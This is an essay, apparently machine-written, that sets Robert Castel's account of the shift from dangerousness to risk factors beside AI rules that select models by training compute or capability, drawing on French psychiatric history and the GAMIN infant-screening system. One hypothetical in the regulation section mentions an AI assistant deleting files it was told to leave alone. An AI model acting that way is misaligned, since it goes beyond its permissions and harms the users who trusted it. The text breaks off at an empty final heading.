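# Castel's shift from dangerousness to risk factors, and whether AI regulation repeats it

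## What background does the comparison need?

In his 1983 essay "De la dangerosité au risque", published in the journal *Actes de la recherche en sciences sociales*, the French sociologist Robert Castel argued that psychiatry and social administration were shifting from judging dangerous individuals to managing whole populations by risk factors. Dangerousness, as he uses the term, is a quality that someone attributes to a particular person and can confirm only if that person later does harm. A risk factor is an abstract characteristic that makes an unwanted event more or less probable, and an official can record it without meeting the person who has it.

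Some forty years later, legislators who wanted to regulate artificial intelligence had to decide which AI models deserved their attention. Several based the decision on the amount of arithmetic used to make a model, which a developer can report before anyone has examined the model. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on general-purpose models made with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This obviously resembles what Castel described, but judging how far the resemblance goes requires some knowledge of French psychiatric history and computing.

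### Castel and his essay

Castel came to psychiatry indirectly. Claude Martin, who wrote his doctorate under Castel, recounts his supervisor's life in the Association française de sociologie's *Bulletin d'histoire de la sociologie* (2025). Castel grew up in a modest family on the edge of Brest. His mother died of cancer in 1943 and his father killed himself two years later. He qualified as a mechanic, which would normally have led to a job in the naval dockyard, but a mathematics teacher who had survived Buchenwald told him to go to the lycée instead. He became a philosophy teacher and then a lecturer at Lille, where he got to know Pierre Bourdieu, who later became one of the most influential sociologists in France. Castel moved into sociology, joined Bourdieu at the Centre de sociologie européenne and contributed to *Un art moyen* (1965), the group's book on the social uses of photography.

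Castel learned about mental hospitals partly through his wife, Françoise, a public psychiatrist whom he sometimes accompanied on duty at the hospital of Villejuif. In 1968 he introduced French readers to *Asylums*, Erving Goffman's study of how patients live in a large mental hospital. He wrote about the social treatment of mental illness for roughly twenty years, and his essay on risk comes near the end of that period. After Françoise's death he turned to the history of wage labour, and his 1995 book on the subject reached a far wider public.

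The other great influence on Castel was Michel Foucault, the philosopher and historian of madness, prisons and sexuality. The obituary *Robert Castel* (Henckes and Lovell, 2013) describes the two men as close from the mid-1960s until the early 1980s. In a late text, *Michel Foucault y la historia del presente*, Castel (2013) said he had taken from Foucault a way of working that he called genealogical. The researcher starts from something troubling in the present and reconstructs the series of changes that produced it. Castel added that his use of Foucault might not be strictly canonical.

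The essay should therefore be read as a historical hypothesis about where certain practices were heading. Castel never presented it as a measurement. In the English version, *From dangerousness to risk* (1991), he qualifies the thesis on the first page with "if this is indeed what is taking place". Near the end, he calls the most extreme form of the new system a myth, though one whose logic was already at work in policy. So it is fair to ask how much of the hypothesis came true.

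Castel had covered the subject at greater length in *La Gestion des risques* (1981), published two years before the French essay. The essay's first note refers readers to the book's third chapter, on "gestion prévisionnelle", or management by forecast. The book also covers the spread of psychological techniques for people who are not ill, which the essay leaves aside. In a new preface to the 2011 reissue, Castel wrote that events had confirmed his hypotheses more fully than anyone could have foreseen. He conceded that computing had been in its infancy in 1981, and that looking for risk factors can do a great deal of good, above all in preventive medicine. But his evidence was mostly that talk of risk had spread to food, terrorism, youth crime and immigration, which does not amount to a test of the hypotheses.

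The essay reached English-speaking readers in 1991 in *The Foucault Effect*, a collection edited by Graham Burchell, Colin Gordon and Peter Miller that also contains two lectures by Foucault and an interview with him. Its inclusion there helped determine who read it. Henckes and Lovell trace Castel's influence on British research into government through risk, such as Nikolas Rose's. In criminology, Cauchie and Chantraine's *Use of Risk in the Government of Crime* credits Castel with findings close to those of the American scholars Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon. Feeley and Simon argued in 1992 that prisons and probation services were giving up the reform of offenders for the statistical management of groups. Castel had reached his findings ten years earlier by studying psychiatry.

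### The asylum, the law of 1838 and the sector

In the early nineteenth century, France built up the asylum as a special institution for people whom doctors had diagnosed as insane, many of whom stayed for life. Courts could not imprison insane people who seemed dangerous, because they were not legally responsible for their acts, but the authorities did not want to leave them at large. The first specialists in mental medicine, then called alienists, proposed "therapeutic isolation" as a solution. A stay in the asylum would be as strict as a prison term, as Castel puts it, but it would be justified as treatment. The law of 30 June 1838 gave this arrangement legal force and settled the insane person's civil status, the place of custody and who paid.

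Every step of the French commitment procedure required someone to form a view about a particular person. A Sénat document from the 1977–78 session describes the procedure as it stood by then. The prefect, the state's representative in each département, could issue a reasoned order committing anyone whose mental state endangered public order or people's safety. Families could also place a relative in an institution and ask to have the patient back before the doctors had pronounced a cure. If a doctor thought the patient might still be a danger, the mayor could suspend the release, but the suspension lapsed after a fortnight unless the prefect decided otherwise.

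People disagreed to the end about who that somebody should be. When the government brought a reform bill to the Sénat in the 1989–90 session, it still praised the old law for the balance it kept between prefect, prosecutor, judge, doctors and families. Critics thought the patient had too small a part in it. In *Question écrite n° 7684*, the deputy Bruno Durieux asked that a psychiatrist chosen by the patient attend the medical examination and be able to contest it. The law's criteria for commitment, which Henckes and Lovell call loose, stayed in effect until the 1990s.

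In the essay, Castel says the law was preventive, since relatives or neighbours had only to notice a symptom and raise the alarm, and doctors could then lock the person up before any harm occurred. In the 2011 preface, he rates its preventive value as very weak or nil, because the authorities still had to wait until the illness showed itself, by which time it was often too late. The two judgements are broadly compatible, because confinement could stop only people whom someone had already identified. Confinement was also expensive, and the number of patients in French psychiatric institutions never rose much above 100,000.

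After the Second World War, reforming psychiatrists in France tried to move care out of the asylum. Castel writes that they improvised at first and found allies among health ministry officials in the 1950s. On 15 March 1960 the ministry issued a circular (an administrative instruction with less force than a statute) that divided France into geographical "sectors". *Organisation et fonctionnement du dispositif de soins psychiatriques*, a review by Lopez and Turan-Pelletier for the French social affairs inspectorate, describes the aim as outpatient care from a multidisciplinary team responsible for all the patients in its territory. *50 ans de sectorisation psychiatrique* (2023), from France's health-economics institute, IRDES, calls the arrangement pioneering. The United States took a similar course in 1963 with its Community Mental Health Centers.

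Under the sector's doctrine of continuity of care, one team was to follow a person from prevention through treatment to after-care, wherever these took place. The change came slowly, and the asylum system still dominated French public psychiatry well into the 1960s. Hospitals have closed many beds since then, but Lopez and Turan-Pelletier point out that private practitioners, private clinics and some public services work outside the sectors. The asylum and the sector are very different for patients, but they belong together for Castel's purposes because in both, the professional who assesses the patient also meets the patient and takes charge of the treatment.

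### Governmentality

Foucault introduced the word "governmentality" in his 1978 lectures at the Collège de France and gave it three meanings, which Chantraine and Cauchie set out in *Risque(s) et gouvernementalité*. First, it names the institutions, calculations and tactics of a kind of power that targets the population, relies mainly on political economy for its knowledge and works through "mechanisms of security". Second, it names the long tendency of Western societies to favour this power over the older powers of sovereignty, which forbids and punishes, and discipline, which watches and corrects individuals. Third, it names the historical process that turned the medieval state of justice into an administrative state and then into one concerned with managing its population.

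Smallpox was one of his examples. In the eighteenth century, doctors and officials began to reason about the disease from statistics. They did not need to know anything about a particular patient to ask how likely people of a given age or town were to catch it or die of it, or how far inoculation changed the odds.

By 1979 Foucault was using "governmentality" more loosely, for how people conduct the conduct of others, and most later research uses it this way. In this sense it means the ways of thinking and the techniques that authorities of any kind use to direct people's behaviour. Chantraine and Cauchie count Castel's 1981 book among the pioneering studies of governmentality.

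Scholars in this tradition tend to treat risk as a way of making events calculable so that someone can govern them. Mitchell Dean, whom Chantraine and Cauchie quote with approval, even says that risk does not exist in reality. This approach helps explain how an office came to sort families by a score, but it is much less useful for judging whether the score is any good. A comparison with AI regulation has to cover both questions. It need not accept Dean's stronger claim, because a rule can be a technique of government and also track a real hazard.

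### Frontier models, training compute and evaluations

The AI models at issue here are very large mathematical functions whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. The developer's computers repeatedly run text or other data through the model, measure how far its predictions miss, and change each parameter slightly to reduce the error. Developers don't write the resulting abilities in by hand, and they often discover what a model can do only after training it. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time, so a frontier model from a few years ago may be ordinary today.

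Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, and the figure is a total, whereas a computer's speed is a rate per second. For a standard language model there is a well-known approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in per token: about two when the model processes the token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the computer works out how to correct the error. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the figure in the EU's Act. The developer chooses both numbers in advance, so it can estimate the total before training begins.

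A capability evaluation tests what a finished or half-finished model can do. Evaluators give the model tasks, such as answering questions about growing a virus or finding a flaw in software, and score the results. They usually try hard to get its best performance, using tools, repeated attempts or additional training, because a poor score may only mean that they prompted it badly. Measuring a model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do when left to choose, requires different tests.

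Legislators need a rule for selecting which general-purpose AI models to regulate because they cannot regulate these models by purpose, as they can most products. A medical device has a use, and its dangers follow from that use, but the same general-purpose model may draft letters, write software and answer questions about toxins. Developers release many models, most too weak to cause large-scale harm, and imposing duties such as safety testing, documentation and incident reporting on all of them would be expensive. A statute cannot list the models by name either, because the list would be out of date within months. Companies will also want to know which duties they face before they spend heavily on training.

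### What can a regulator judge?

Suppose a company has trained a new model and plans to sell it as an assistant that can operate a customer's computer. An official deciding whether the model needs special safeguards could look at three different things.

One basis for regulating a model is a measurable input, such as training compute. An official checks the number against the company's records and compares it with a legal threshold, without having to run the model. Two models with the same number are treated the same, even if one learned mostly from chemistry papers and the other from novels.

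A rule can also define a category by ability. It sets a level of skill, called a capability threshold, and requires safeguards for any model that reaches it. One example is being able to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The threshold can be written before any model reaches it, but someone then has to test each model to find out whether it does.

The last is the conduct of a particular system, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and users. The same model can answer shoppers' questions in one system and administer a hospital's servers in another. To judge conduct, the official would use logs, incident reports and on-site trials to study what this assistant did in its actual setting, such as whether it kept to its permissions or deleted files it had been told to leave alone.

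Training compute at first seems to resemble an entry in one of the files that worried Castel, and studying conduct seems to resemble a psychiatrist's examination of a patient. Ability is harder to place, because people define it in the abstract but apply it by examination.

The question is whether rules that select AI models by training compute or by category of ability follow the same logic as the shift Castel described, and what regulators gain and miss by using them instead of judging particular systems. The answer depends partly on whether Castel was right about France and whether risk factors predict harm better than an expert who has examined the case. It also depends on what compute thresholds and capability tests pick out, and on who decides once the results are in. Researchers have already studied the EU's AI Act as a form of governmentality, but none seems to have applied Castel's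 essay to compute thresholds, so the comparison has no settled literature behind it and must be judged on its details.

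## What did Castel say changed when danger became risk?

Castel writes that for nineteenth-century psychiatrists, a risk was a mentally ill person who might suddenly do something violent. The doctor had to identify such people, and claimed to find dangerousness in them. Castel thinks this notion contains a paradox, because it treats dangerousness as a quality of the patient, yet only a violent act can prove that the patient had it. Until then, the doctor has only an estimate that certain symptoms make a certain act more likely.

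Psychiatric labels made predictions sound like observations. A doctor who wrote "monomaniac" in a file seemed to be naming an illness, but he was also predicting what the patient might do, often before the patient had done anything. Good behaviour could not refute the prediction. In an 1874 report on the asylums, three doctors told the interior minister that patients who were harmless today might become dangerous tomorrow. Even a criminal record does not make the prediction certain, since a man who has attacked someone once may never do it again.

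### Which mistakes come to light

A doctor who releases a patient who then kills someone is publicly blamed, but if a doctor confines a patient who would have harmed nobody, no one finds out, because the patient never gets the chance to show it. Castel says that psychiatrists therefore generally acted when in doubt. He quotes the psychiatrist Lunier, who commented in 1848 on a newspaper report of a sudden attack. Lunier thought such accidents would stop if people did not wait for lunatics to commit a serious crime before locking them up. The journal he wrote for, the *Annales médico-psychologiques*, had a regular section for such stories.

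A little arithmetic, which is not in Castel, shows how strong the pull is. Let p be the probability that the patient will do serious harm if free, H the cost of that harm, and C the cost of confining someone needlessly. A doctor who counts both kinds of mistake should confine the patient when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H).

If the harm is nine times as bad as a needless confinement, the doctor should confine the patient once the probability of harm passes one in ten. But if nobody ever blames the doctor for needless confinement, even a humane and careful doctor has reason to act as if it did no harm. The threshold then falls to zero, and any suspicion is enough to confine someone.

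Castel says that a needless confinement "will certainly never be known to be such". This is roughly right for a single patient, but it is possible to check across a large group. Pratt (2001), in *Dangerosité, risque et technologies du pouvoir*, traces the laws that allowed courts, mainly in English-speaking countries, to detain habitual or dangerous offenders indefinitely. After the Second World War, a growing body of research found that courts were mostly using these laws on offenders who were not dangerous. Governments kept the powers anyway. When the British Parliament abolished preventive detention in 1967, it replaced it with an extended sentence that carried special powers over dangerous offenders. It seems that ministers, like doctors, are inclined to confine people as a precaution, and that evidence of needless confinement does not necessarily change this.

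### Why confinement could not go further

Castel gives two reasons why confining people when in doubt was a crude form of prevention. The diagnoses were fallible, and a doctor could make them only one patient at a time. Confinement was also too expensive to extend to everyone who aroused suspicion, and Castel's figure of 100,000 patients is very small compared with the number of dangers psychiatrists believed they saw.

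His figure holds up fairly well. In Coldefy's *La prise en charge de la santé mentale* (2007), a collection of French health ministry statistics, François Chapireau reports 110,188 patients in 1939, in hospitals with only 85,000 authorised places. The number of patients present on a given day was stable relative to the population from 1955 to 1969, when it was 236 per 100,000 inhabitants, or just under 120,000 people. By 1978 it had fallen to 175 per 100,000. However, the counts include voluntary patients from 1958 onwards, so not everyone counted had been locked up for being dangerous. Psychiatric hospitals have shrunk a good deal since then, and *L'offre de soins de psychiatrie dans les établissements de santé* (2026), from the ministry's statistics office, DREES, counts 50,216 full-time psychiatric beds in 2024.

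Chapireau's figures in Coldefy show that annual admissions rose from 99 per 100,000 inhabitants in 1950 to 380 in 1978. Stays grew shorter, so admissions could rise while the number of patients in hospital stayed steady. Most of the growth after 1967 came from former patients returning, whose admission rate rose from 122 to 230 by 1978, while the rate of first admissions rose only from 144 to 149. Hospitals were seeing the same people more often, which fits Castel's view that confinement could not reach the population at large.

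Meanwhile, psychiatrists kept expanding the category of people they considered dangerous. They had begun with patients who were visibly deranged, and then described disorders of the will and the instincts in people who reasoned perfectly well. In 1912 two of them, Sérieux and Libert, asked what to do with people who were too lucid for the asylum, too irresponsible for prison, and too harmful to leave at liberty. The category could grow indefinitely, beyond what the asylums could hold.

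### Morel, eugenics and Caplan

Some psychiatrists had seen the problem early. Castel gives most credit to Bénédict Morel, who is better known for his theory of degeneration, which held that physical and mental defects get worse as they pass down a family. In the mid-nineteenth century, Morel studied how often mental illness and other abnormalities occurred among the poor, and related the frequency to their food and drink, housing and sexual behaviour. Castel sees this as already reasoning about risk, because Morel was working with correlations rather than patients. Morel wanted the authorities to keep a special watch on these groups. He asked the prefect of Seine-Inférieure for help in "penetrating the interior of families" and compiling statistics on the département but, according to Castel's later account, did not get it.

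Morel had no new way of acting on what he knew. He proposed a "generalized moral treatment", but asylum doctors already gave their patients moral treatment, a regime of routine, persuasion and the doctor's own authority. He distinguished "defensive" prevention, which meant internment, from "preventive" prevention, but the second kind was for people whom doctors had already separated from society. It was meant to strengthen them before they went home, so that fewer relapsed. Castel blames a lack of suitable techniques. That explanation may be too generous to doctors of the period, since better food and housing required no psychiatric technique, though they did require money and political support that an asylum doctor could not secure.

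Eugenics grew out of the same interest in degeneration, and Castel treats it as a second way of reasoning from risk. Eugenicists cared less about curing or restraining individuals than about preventing a supposed hereditary threat from reaching the next generation. Sterilisation didn't require a hospital bed, so they could apply it far more widely than confinement and on much looser grounds. In 1914 the president of the American psychiatrists' association said that sterilising every "feeble-minded" person, habitual criminal and confirmed drunkard would practically end the reproduction of mental defect within a decade or two. He compared it to vaccinating the whole world against smallpox. Castel says that almost all American states passed sterilisation laws, although he cites only one example.

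Castel thinks two things held eugenics back. Its supporters had to claim that the conditions they wanted to prevent were hereditary, which in most cases nobody had shown. Then the Nazis discredited the programme morally and politically. Castel suspects that without them it would have had a fine future, and he leaves open whether the discredit is permanent. He mentions a French doctor who in 1918 proposed an institute for killing "degenerates" painlessly with laughing gas. The proposal did not become French policy. Chapireau, in Coldefy, estimates that there were between 42,000 and 48,000 excess deaths among psychiatric patients from 1939 to 1946, but he finds neither extermination nor eugenics behind them. The hospitals were overcrowded and badly run before the war, and the patients went hungry during it.

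After the war, Gerald Caplan's *Principles of preventive psychiatry* (1964) offered psychiatrists a way to pursue prevention without confinement. It brought psychiatry into public health, where "primary prevention" means reducing the chance that people fall ill. Caplan wanted psychiatrists to advise legislators and officials, help change laws and try to influence public attitudes through schools and the mass media. Castel called this a programme of political intervention and asked what qualified psychiatrists to carry it out, when plenty of other people knew more about reforming schools or environmental policy. He also thought that warnings at the time about "psychiatric imperialism" were overdone, because psychiatrists had learned what they knew from individual patients and had much less power than their critics supposed.

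American practice partly supports him. President Kennedy had spoken of preventing mental illness before Congress set up the community mental health centres, but according to the article *Preventive psychiatry*, the centres had a mandate for only negligible preventive work, such as consultation and education. Morel and Caplan both wanted to act on whole populations and expected to do so by sending doctors.

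### Risk without a dangerous person

Castel argues that the obstacle disappears once prevention no longer has to start with meeting a person. This becomes possible when planners separate risk from danger. He defines a risk as the effect of a combination of abstract factors, which can be present without any particular person being dangerous.

In outline, planners decide what they want to prevent, and specialists choose characteristics that seem to go with it. Officials record those characteristics for everyone in the population. Someone visits the people concerned only after a rule has combined the entries and selected their files. Castel's main example is GAMIN, a French computer system that from 1976 selected infants for a visit using medical and social facts about them and their mothers. The planner starts with a general definition of the dangers to be avoided and works back to the people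 who should be looked at, whereas the psychiatrist used to start with a patient who was behaving strangely.

Castel says that the new policies take the individual apart and put together a combination of factors. Suppose, for example, that an office records ten yes-or-no facts about every family and raises an alert when at least three of the answers are yes. One family reaches three because the father is out of work, the flat is overcrowded and a grandparent drinks. Another reaches it because the mother has been ill, the family has moved twice in a year and an older child has missed school. The two families have nothing in common except their score, and neither has done anything to a child. There are 120 ways to have exactly three of the ten factors, and each raises the same alert.

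Castel describes the result as suspicion without symptoms. Even under the law of 1838, someone had to notice something wrong first. Now a person can come under suspicion just for having characteristics that specialists have chosen as risk factors. Castel compares the change to the move from Euclidean to non-Euclidean geometry, which made familiar three-dimensional space one case among many. The dangerous lunatic likewise becomes one case among a huge number of possible combinations of factors, most of which nobody would have thought to fear.

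The supply of risks is therefore endless, because no one can be certain that any situation is free of them. Castel lists alcohol, tobacco, bad eating habits, road accidents, pollution and the weather. He had also heard of a conference about earthquakes on the Côte d'Azur, where speakers were indignant that the subject had received so little attention. He grants that the risk may be real, but says that discussing it in this way creates work for experts, raises building costs, affects where tourists go and leaves everyone a little more anxious. He accuses the people behind preventive campaigns of never considering the harm that prevention can do.

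Castel does not estimate that harm or weigh it against the lives that prevention saves. For tobacco this is a serious omission, though he partly repairs it in his 2011 preface. An endless supply of risks also does not permit endless intervention. Computers can flag any number of families, but someone has to pay the social workers who visit them, so the limit becomes the number of visits instead of the number of beds.

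Doctors who favoured screening had already made a more modest case for it. Jeanneret (1974), in *A propos des facteurs de risque, du dépistage sélectif et des registres*, an editorial in a journal of preventive medicine, compared selecting children by risk factors with two alternatives. Examining every child thoroughly and repeatedly was utopian and too expensive. Leaving it to chance, so that a doctor saw a child only for a vaccination, an illness or a worried parent, meant that many children might go unexamined. Selection was supposed to be cheaper than examining everyone and less haphazard than leaving it to chance. A planner can therefore use risk factors simply because there are too few doctors, without the dream of abolishing accidents that Castel says motivates prevention in general.

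### Watching without a watched subject

Castel calls the new form of surveillance systematic predetection. Planners search a whole population for risk factors before anyone has shown a symptom, and can do so without seeing or even picturing the people on file. He contrasts this with the panopticon, a prison design by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham that Foucault had made famous in *Discipline and Punish* (1975). A guard in a central tower can see into every cell in the ring around it, but the prisoners cannot see the guard, so they have to behave as if someone were always watching.

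Even the panopticon, often a byword for impersonal control, depends on a kind of presence. Each prisoner is physically in a cell and knows about the tower. Castel finds the same dependence in barracks, factories, boarding schools and psychiatric hospitals, where the people in charge had to have the inmates in front of them, however harsh or anonymous the institution was. The police had long kept secret files on absent people, but it struck Castel as new that administrators were doing something similar openly and calling it science.

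The contrast between predetection and the panopticon is sharper than Castel makes it. Prisoners in a panopticon control themselves because they think someone may be watching. A family that does not know about its file has no such reason to change its behaviour, so predetection by itself disciplines nobody. Administrators use it only to decide where to send help or inspectors. This may be why Castel heads his final pages with the question of whether a "post-disciplinary" order is coming, and why he says its planners care more about efficiency than discipline.

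Castel writes that general medicine had long been drifting towards doctors examining the patient's records more than the patient. Several specialists would each add a page to a file and might never speak to one another, which the psychoanalyst Michael Balint called "the collusion of anonymity". Both the defenders and the critics of psychiatry were slow to notice that the relationship between doctor and patient was becoming less important, because they were still arguing about whether to improve it or expose it as repression.

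Castel combines two changes that can occur separately. Planners now look at everyone, and they no longer meet the people they select. In a note, he recalls a proposal, on which President Nixon sought advice in 1969, to test all American children between six and eight for violent and homicidal tendencies. Those with "delinquent tendencies" would have received anything from counselling to compulsory enrolment in special camps. The government's mental health institute replied that the necessary tests were not good enough. The plan would have applied the old idea of dangerousness on a national scale, with little use of abstract factors, because testers would have met every child and looked for something dangerous inside each one.

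### Different paths for different people

The system Castel describes also covers what happens to people after they are picked out. The asylum had segregated its patients, and later social policy had tried to bring people back into ordinary life, sometimes by force. Castel sees a third possibility, in which administrators assess what people can do and direct them onto separate paths according to how well they can compete. His example is the French law of 30 June 1975 on disabled people, which by his count concerned about two million individuals.

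The *Loi d'orientation en faveur des personnes handicapées* (1975), published in the *Journal officiel*, provides for two commissions in each département, one for the education of disabled children and one for the employment of adults. The adult commission decides whether someone counts as a disabled worker, what direction they should take, which establishments are suitable and whether to grant certain allowances. If ordinary work proves impossible, there are two main alternatives. People whose working capacity reaches a set percentage of the normal level can enter a sheltered workshop, where they are legally employees and have a minimum wage. Those below that percentage can go to a *centre d'aide par le travail*, or work-help centre, which combines some work with social and medical support.

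A percentage determines whether someone becomes an employee or the user of a service. Castel stresses that neither place is medical. A specialist's assessment sends the person there, but the specialist need not treat them afterwards, which loosened the old tie between knowing a patient and having power over the treatment. Castel also quotes Simone Veil, the health minister, who told the Sénat that in future the disabled would be those the commissions recognised as disabled. By that definition, disability depends on an administrative decision as well as a physical or mental condition.

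But he leaves out much of the law, which still gives the individual a place in the procedure. Under the provisions printed in the *Journal officiel*, the adult commission must give reasons for its decisions and review them periodically. It must summon the disabled person, who may bring someone along. If the person prefers a particular establishment of the right type that can take them, the commission must include it among those it names, wherever it is. The person can also appeal decisions about establishments and allowances to a social security tribunal. The opening article makes it a national duty to keep disabled people in ordinary surroundings whenever their abilities and families allow.

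Others have seen the same features as progress. *Cinquante ans de la loi de 1975 sur le handicap*, a fiftieth-anniversary review, presents the law as the first comprehensive legal recognition of disabled people in France, based on national solidarity, and praises its break with a purely medical approach. Castel had described that break as the replacement of treatment by administrative assignment. In his preface to Coldefy, the psychiatrist Gérard Massé lists the law among the things that helped patients leave psychiatric hospitals. Castel therefore seems to have described the direction of the change correctly, but whether it was a loss depends on the alternative, which for many of these people was a hospital ward. Université de Poitiers' *Legislation and regulations* explains that a single commission for disabled people's rights and autonomy has since replaced the two bodies.

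The example is also limited as evidence because nobody is predetected under the 1975 law. By Castel's own description, the commissions deal with people who seek a benefit or a place, or for whom someone else seeks one, and specialists assess each case. The law does mention handicaps that doctors discover during routine examinations of young children, but these are present conditions, not statistical risks. Castel therefore has one example of selecting people at a distance and another of directing them onto separate paths, but no example of a single programme that did both.

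Castel suggested that it might become technically possible to "programme populations themselves" by assessing everyone's performance and likely deficiencies. Administrators could do for exceptionally gifted children what they already did for disabled adults, and prepare them for careers that needed their talents. At the extreme, society would consist of routes laid out in advance, with highly competitive sectors for some people and a refuge, or a dump, for the rest. Some French writers of the time were already recommending such a "two-speed" society. Castel thought the idea might appeal to governments that were cutting welfare, as Reagan's was, because steering people costs less than keeping them in institutions.

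### What Castel observed and what he projected

Most of this last part is conjecture, as Castel acknowledges. He had seen a national screening system, a disability law and many preventive campaigns, but he had not seen anyone programme a population. He admits that no government had yet made politically scandalous use of the new possibilities, though this did not entirely reassure him. He used the word "myth" for prevention so perfect that it would need neither repression nor welfare.

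Castel had been just as careful in 1981. In the introduction to his book, he described the work as a reconstruction of a trend and said its scope was limited, because his evidence came only from psychiatry and neighbouring fields and he could only suggest how the trend fitted into wider political change. Thirty years later he still warned readers against becoming paranoid and seeing *Minority Report* everywhere, a reference to the film in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. He wanted readers to ask who combines the data, how, and for what purpose.

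Castel wrote that the new methods were developing "alongside" the older ones and that coercive institutions were still there, so he did not claim that risk had replaced danger altogether. On this he was more right than some of his readers. Pratt shows that laws against dangerous offenders revived from the 1970s, just when one would have expected them to fade away. English courts had sent only 325 people to preventive detention between 1928 and 1945, and seven in 1962. When lawmakers revived the idea, they aimed mainly at repeated violent and sexual crime, and interest shifted from how many offences someone had committed to what they might do next. Statistical methods were introduced to predict this. In France too, according to *Dangerosité et droits fondamentaux*, dangerousness now underpins measures to monitor, treat or neutralise individuals, even though lawyers struggle to define the word.

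In these cases officials use risk factors to decide whether a particular person is dangerous, which combines the two ideas Castel separated. His claim that "there is no longer a subject" cannot be right as it stands. *Pre-Crime and the 'Control Society'* (2023) offers a better version, in which medicine and criminal justice still target individuals but understand them as members of a group with a certain level of risk. A profile, which may be only a score, replaces the long case history.

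Castel partly concedes that the individual still matters. He writes that intervention no longer targets a particular individual, "or at least not to begin with". A social worker visits the family that the system has flagged and has to find out whether there is any real danger. The abstract factors therefore select who is examined, and the examination of the individual comes afterwards. Laws that use training compute to choose which AI models a developer must test follow the same order.

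That order changes which mistakes come to light, although Castel does not mention this. A psychiatrist who confined a harmless patient never learned of the error. A social worker who visits a harmless family may well find nothing wrong, close the file and report a false positive. Nobody visits the families that the rule passed over, so a false negative among them stays hidden until a child comes to harm. If the social worker arranges help and the child turns out fine, the old uncertainty returns, because nobody can tell whether the help prevented harm or the family never needed it.

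## What happened to the screening system Castel used as his example?

GAMIN stands for *Gestion automatisée de médecine infantile* (automated management of infant medicine), and *gamin* is also an everyday French word for a child. The health ministry built the system for the *Protection maternelle et infantile* (PMI), the public health service for mothers and young children. For *Le système GAMIN*, Colette Hoffsaes (1982) talked to the officials who designed it and to the activists and unions who fought it. She explains that France created the PMI in 1945 to reduce infant mortality, which fell from 60 per thousand in 1948 to 12.6 in 1976. By the 1970s so few infants died that the service was losing its purpose, so the ministry turned it towards preventing disability and wanted it to concentrate on the groups statistically most at risk. Officials took this idea of target groups from marketing.

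On 15 July 1970 Parliament passed a law that required doctors to examine all young children and record on a certificate any anomaly that might cause lasting disability. Families had to produce the certificates to receive their family allowances. Neither the law nor the debates on it mentioned priority targets, and the law did not expressly provide for computers. Officials added the sorting of children later. In a circular of 13 June 1973, the ministry announced its plan for a computerised file of children at risk.

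### How the computer selected a child

Doctors filled in the certificates on the eighth day after birth, at nine months and at two years. Each certificate had two parts. The family-allowance office received one as proof of the examination, and the PMI received the other, which recorded the medical findings and the parents' occupations and nationality.

When clerks entered a certificate, the computer compared it with a list of criteria. If it found a match, it printed a "priority child" sheet giving the reasons. The local PMI service then had to decide what to do. It could conclude that the child needed nothing, or that help would be useful but nobody was free to give it. It could also send someone to the home or contact the family's doctor. In every case the service had to return a form with its decision and any corrections to the file. The sheet therefore started an enquiry without deciding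 its outcome, as notifications do under AI law.

Castel's list of criteria includes the mother's illnesses and social facts, such as her being unmarried, under age or foreign. Hoffsaes gives a shorter list. She says that the sheets cited medical reasons, the parents' occupations or both, and that the social criteria were rudimentary. The *2eme rapport d'activité* (1982) of France's data-protection authority, the CNIL (Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés), helps to explain the difference. The CNIL counted about 170 medical and social risk factors in GAMIN's model. Some came straight from the certificate, while the computer generated others by combining entries. The PMI doctor in each département could also adapt the criteria, and the national list of generally accepted ones was much shorter than the list of items on the certificates. Castel may have been describing what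 doctors recorded, or what counted in particular départements, rather than what triggered a sheet everywhere.

The start dates are easier to reconcile. The CNIL gives 1973, Hoffsaes 1974 and Castel 1976. The ministry issued its circular in 1973 and installed the system one département at a time, so either of the first two dates is reasonable. Castel's is too late, because social workers in Paris were already refusing to cooperate at the end of 1974. GAMIN never covered the whole country. Each département's elected council paid for its PMI, so the ministry had to persuade the councils one by one. By 1981 the system was running in 34 départements according to the CNIL, or 35 according to Hoffsaes, where about 60 per cent of France's young children lived.

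### How well it worked

The PMI received more than 90 per cent of the certificates from birth, but the later ones arrived much less reliably. Many were also incomplete. Doctors hesitated to hand over facts that an organisation they did not control might use against a young patient, and Hoffsaes thinks most of them left such facts out. The computer was also slow, and PMI teams sometimes had to decide which children to follow before any sheet arrived.

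The system had a deeper fault in how it handled social information. Families supplied this information themselves, and social workers checked it only for children the computer had already flagged. The file therefore became more accurate only for those children.

Hoffsaes heard complaints everywhere that the follow-up procedure was ineffective. It seemed to work less well than ordinary contacts between doctors and social workers, except where the PMI was badly short of staff. But neither she nor the CNIL reports how many flagged children needed help, or how many unflagged children did, so their accounts don't show whether GAMIN could predict anything. The complaints show that many professionals found the sheets useless, which is weaker evidence than a count of wrong predictions would be.

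A few understaffed services found GAMIN a relief, and the PMI gained staff while the system was being introduced. Even reluctant doctors admitted that the certificates had improved their relations with hospitals. The ministry had spent a little over ten million francs on the system, not counting what the départements paid to run it.

Simone Veil, the health minister, disliked GAMIN because she feared for civil liberties, but she kept it and asked the social affairs inspectorate to study its effectiveness and security. The two inspectors, Aurégan and Clerc, reported in November 1977. According to Hoffsaes, they were very critical of the system but recommended strengthening it. They thought that the safeguards made GAMIN less effective without making it reliably secure, and that the ministry should integrate it more fully.

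The inspectors defined security to include preventing the computer from determining a child's future, but they examined only the danger that someone might misuse the file. Many social workers were more worried about the effect on the child's future. They argued that a label attached to a small child could help cause the problem it predicted. The ministry stopped extending GAMIN around this time, while it waited for France's data-protection law of 6 January 1978 to take effect.

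### The social workers' refusal

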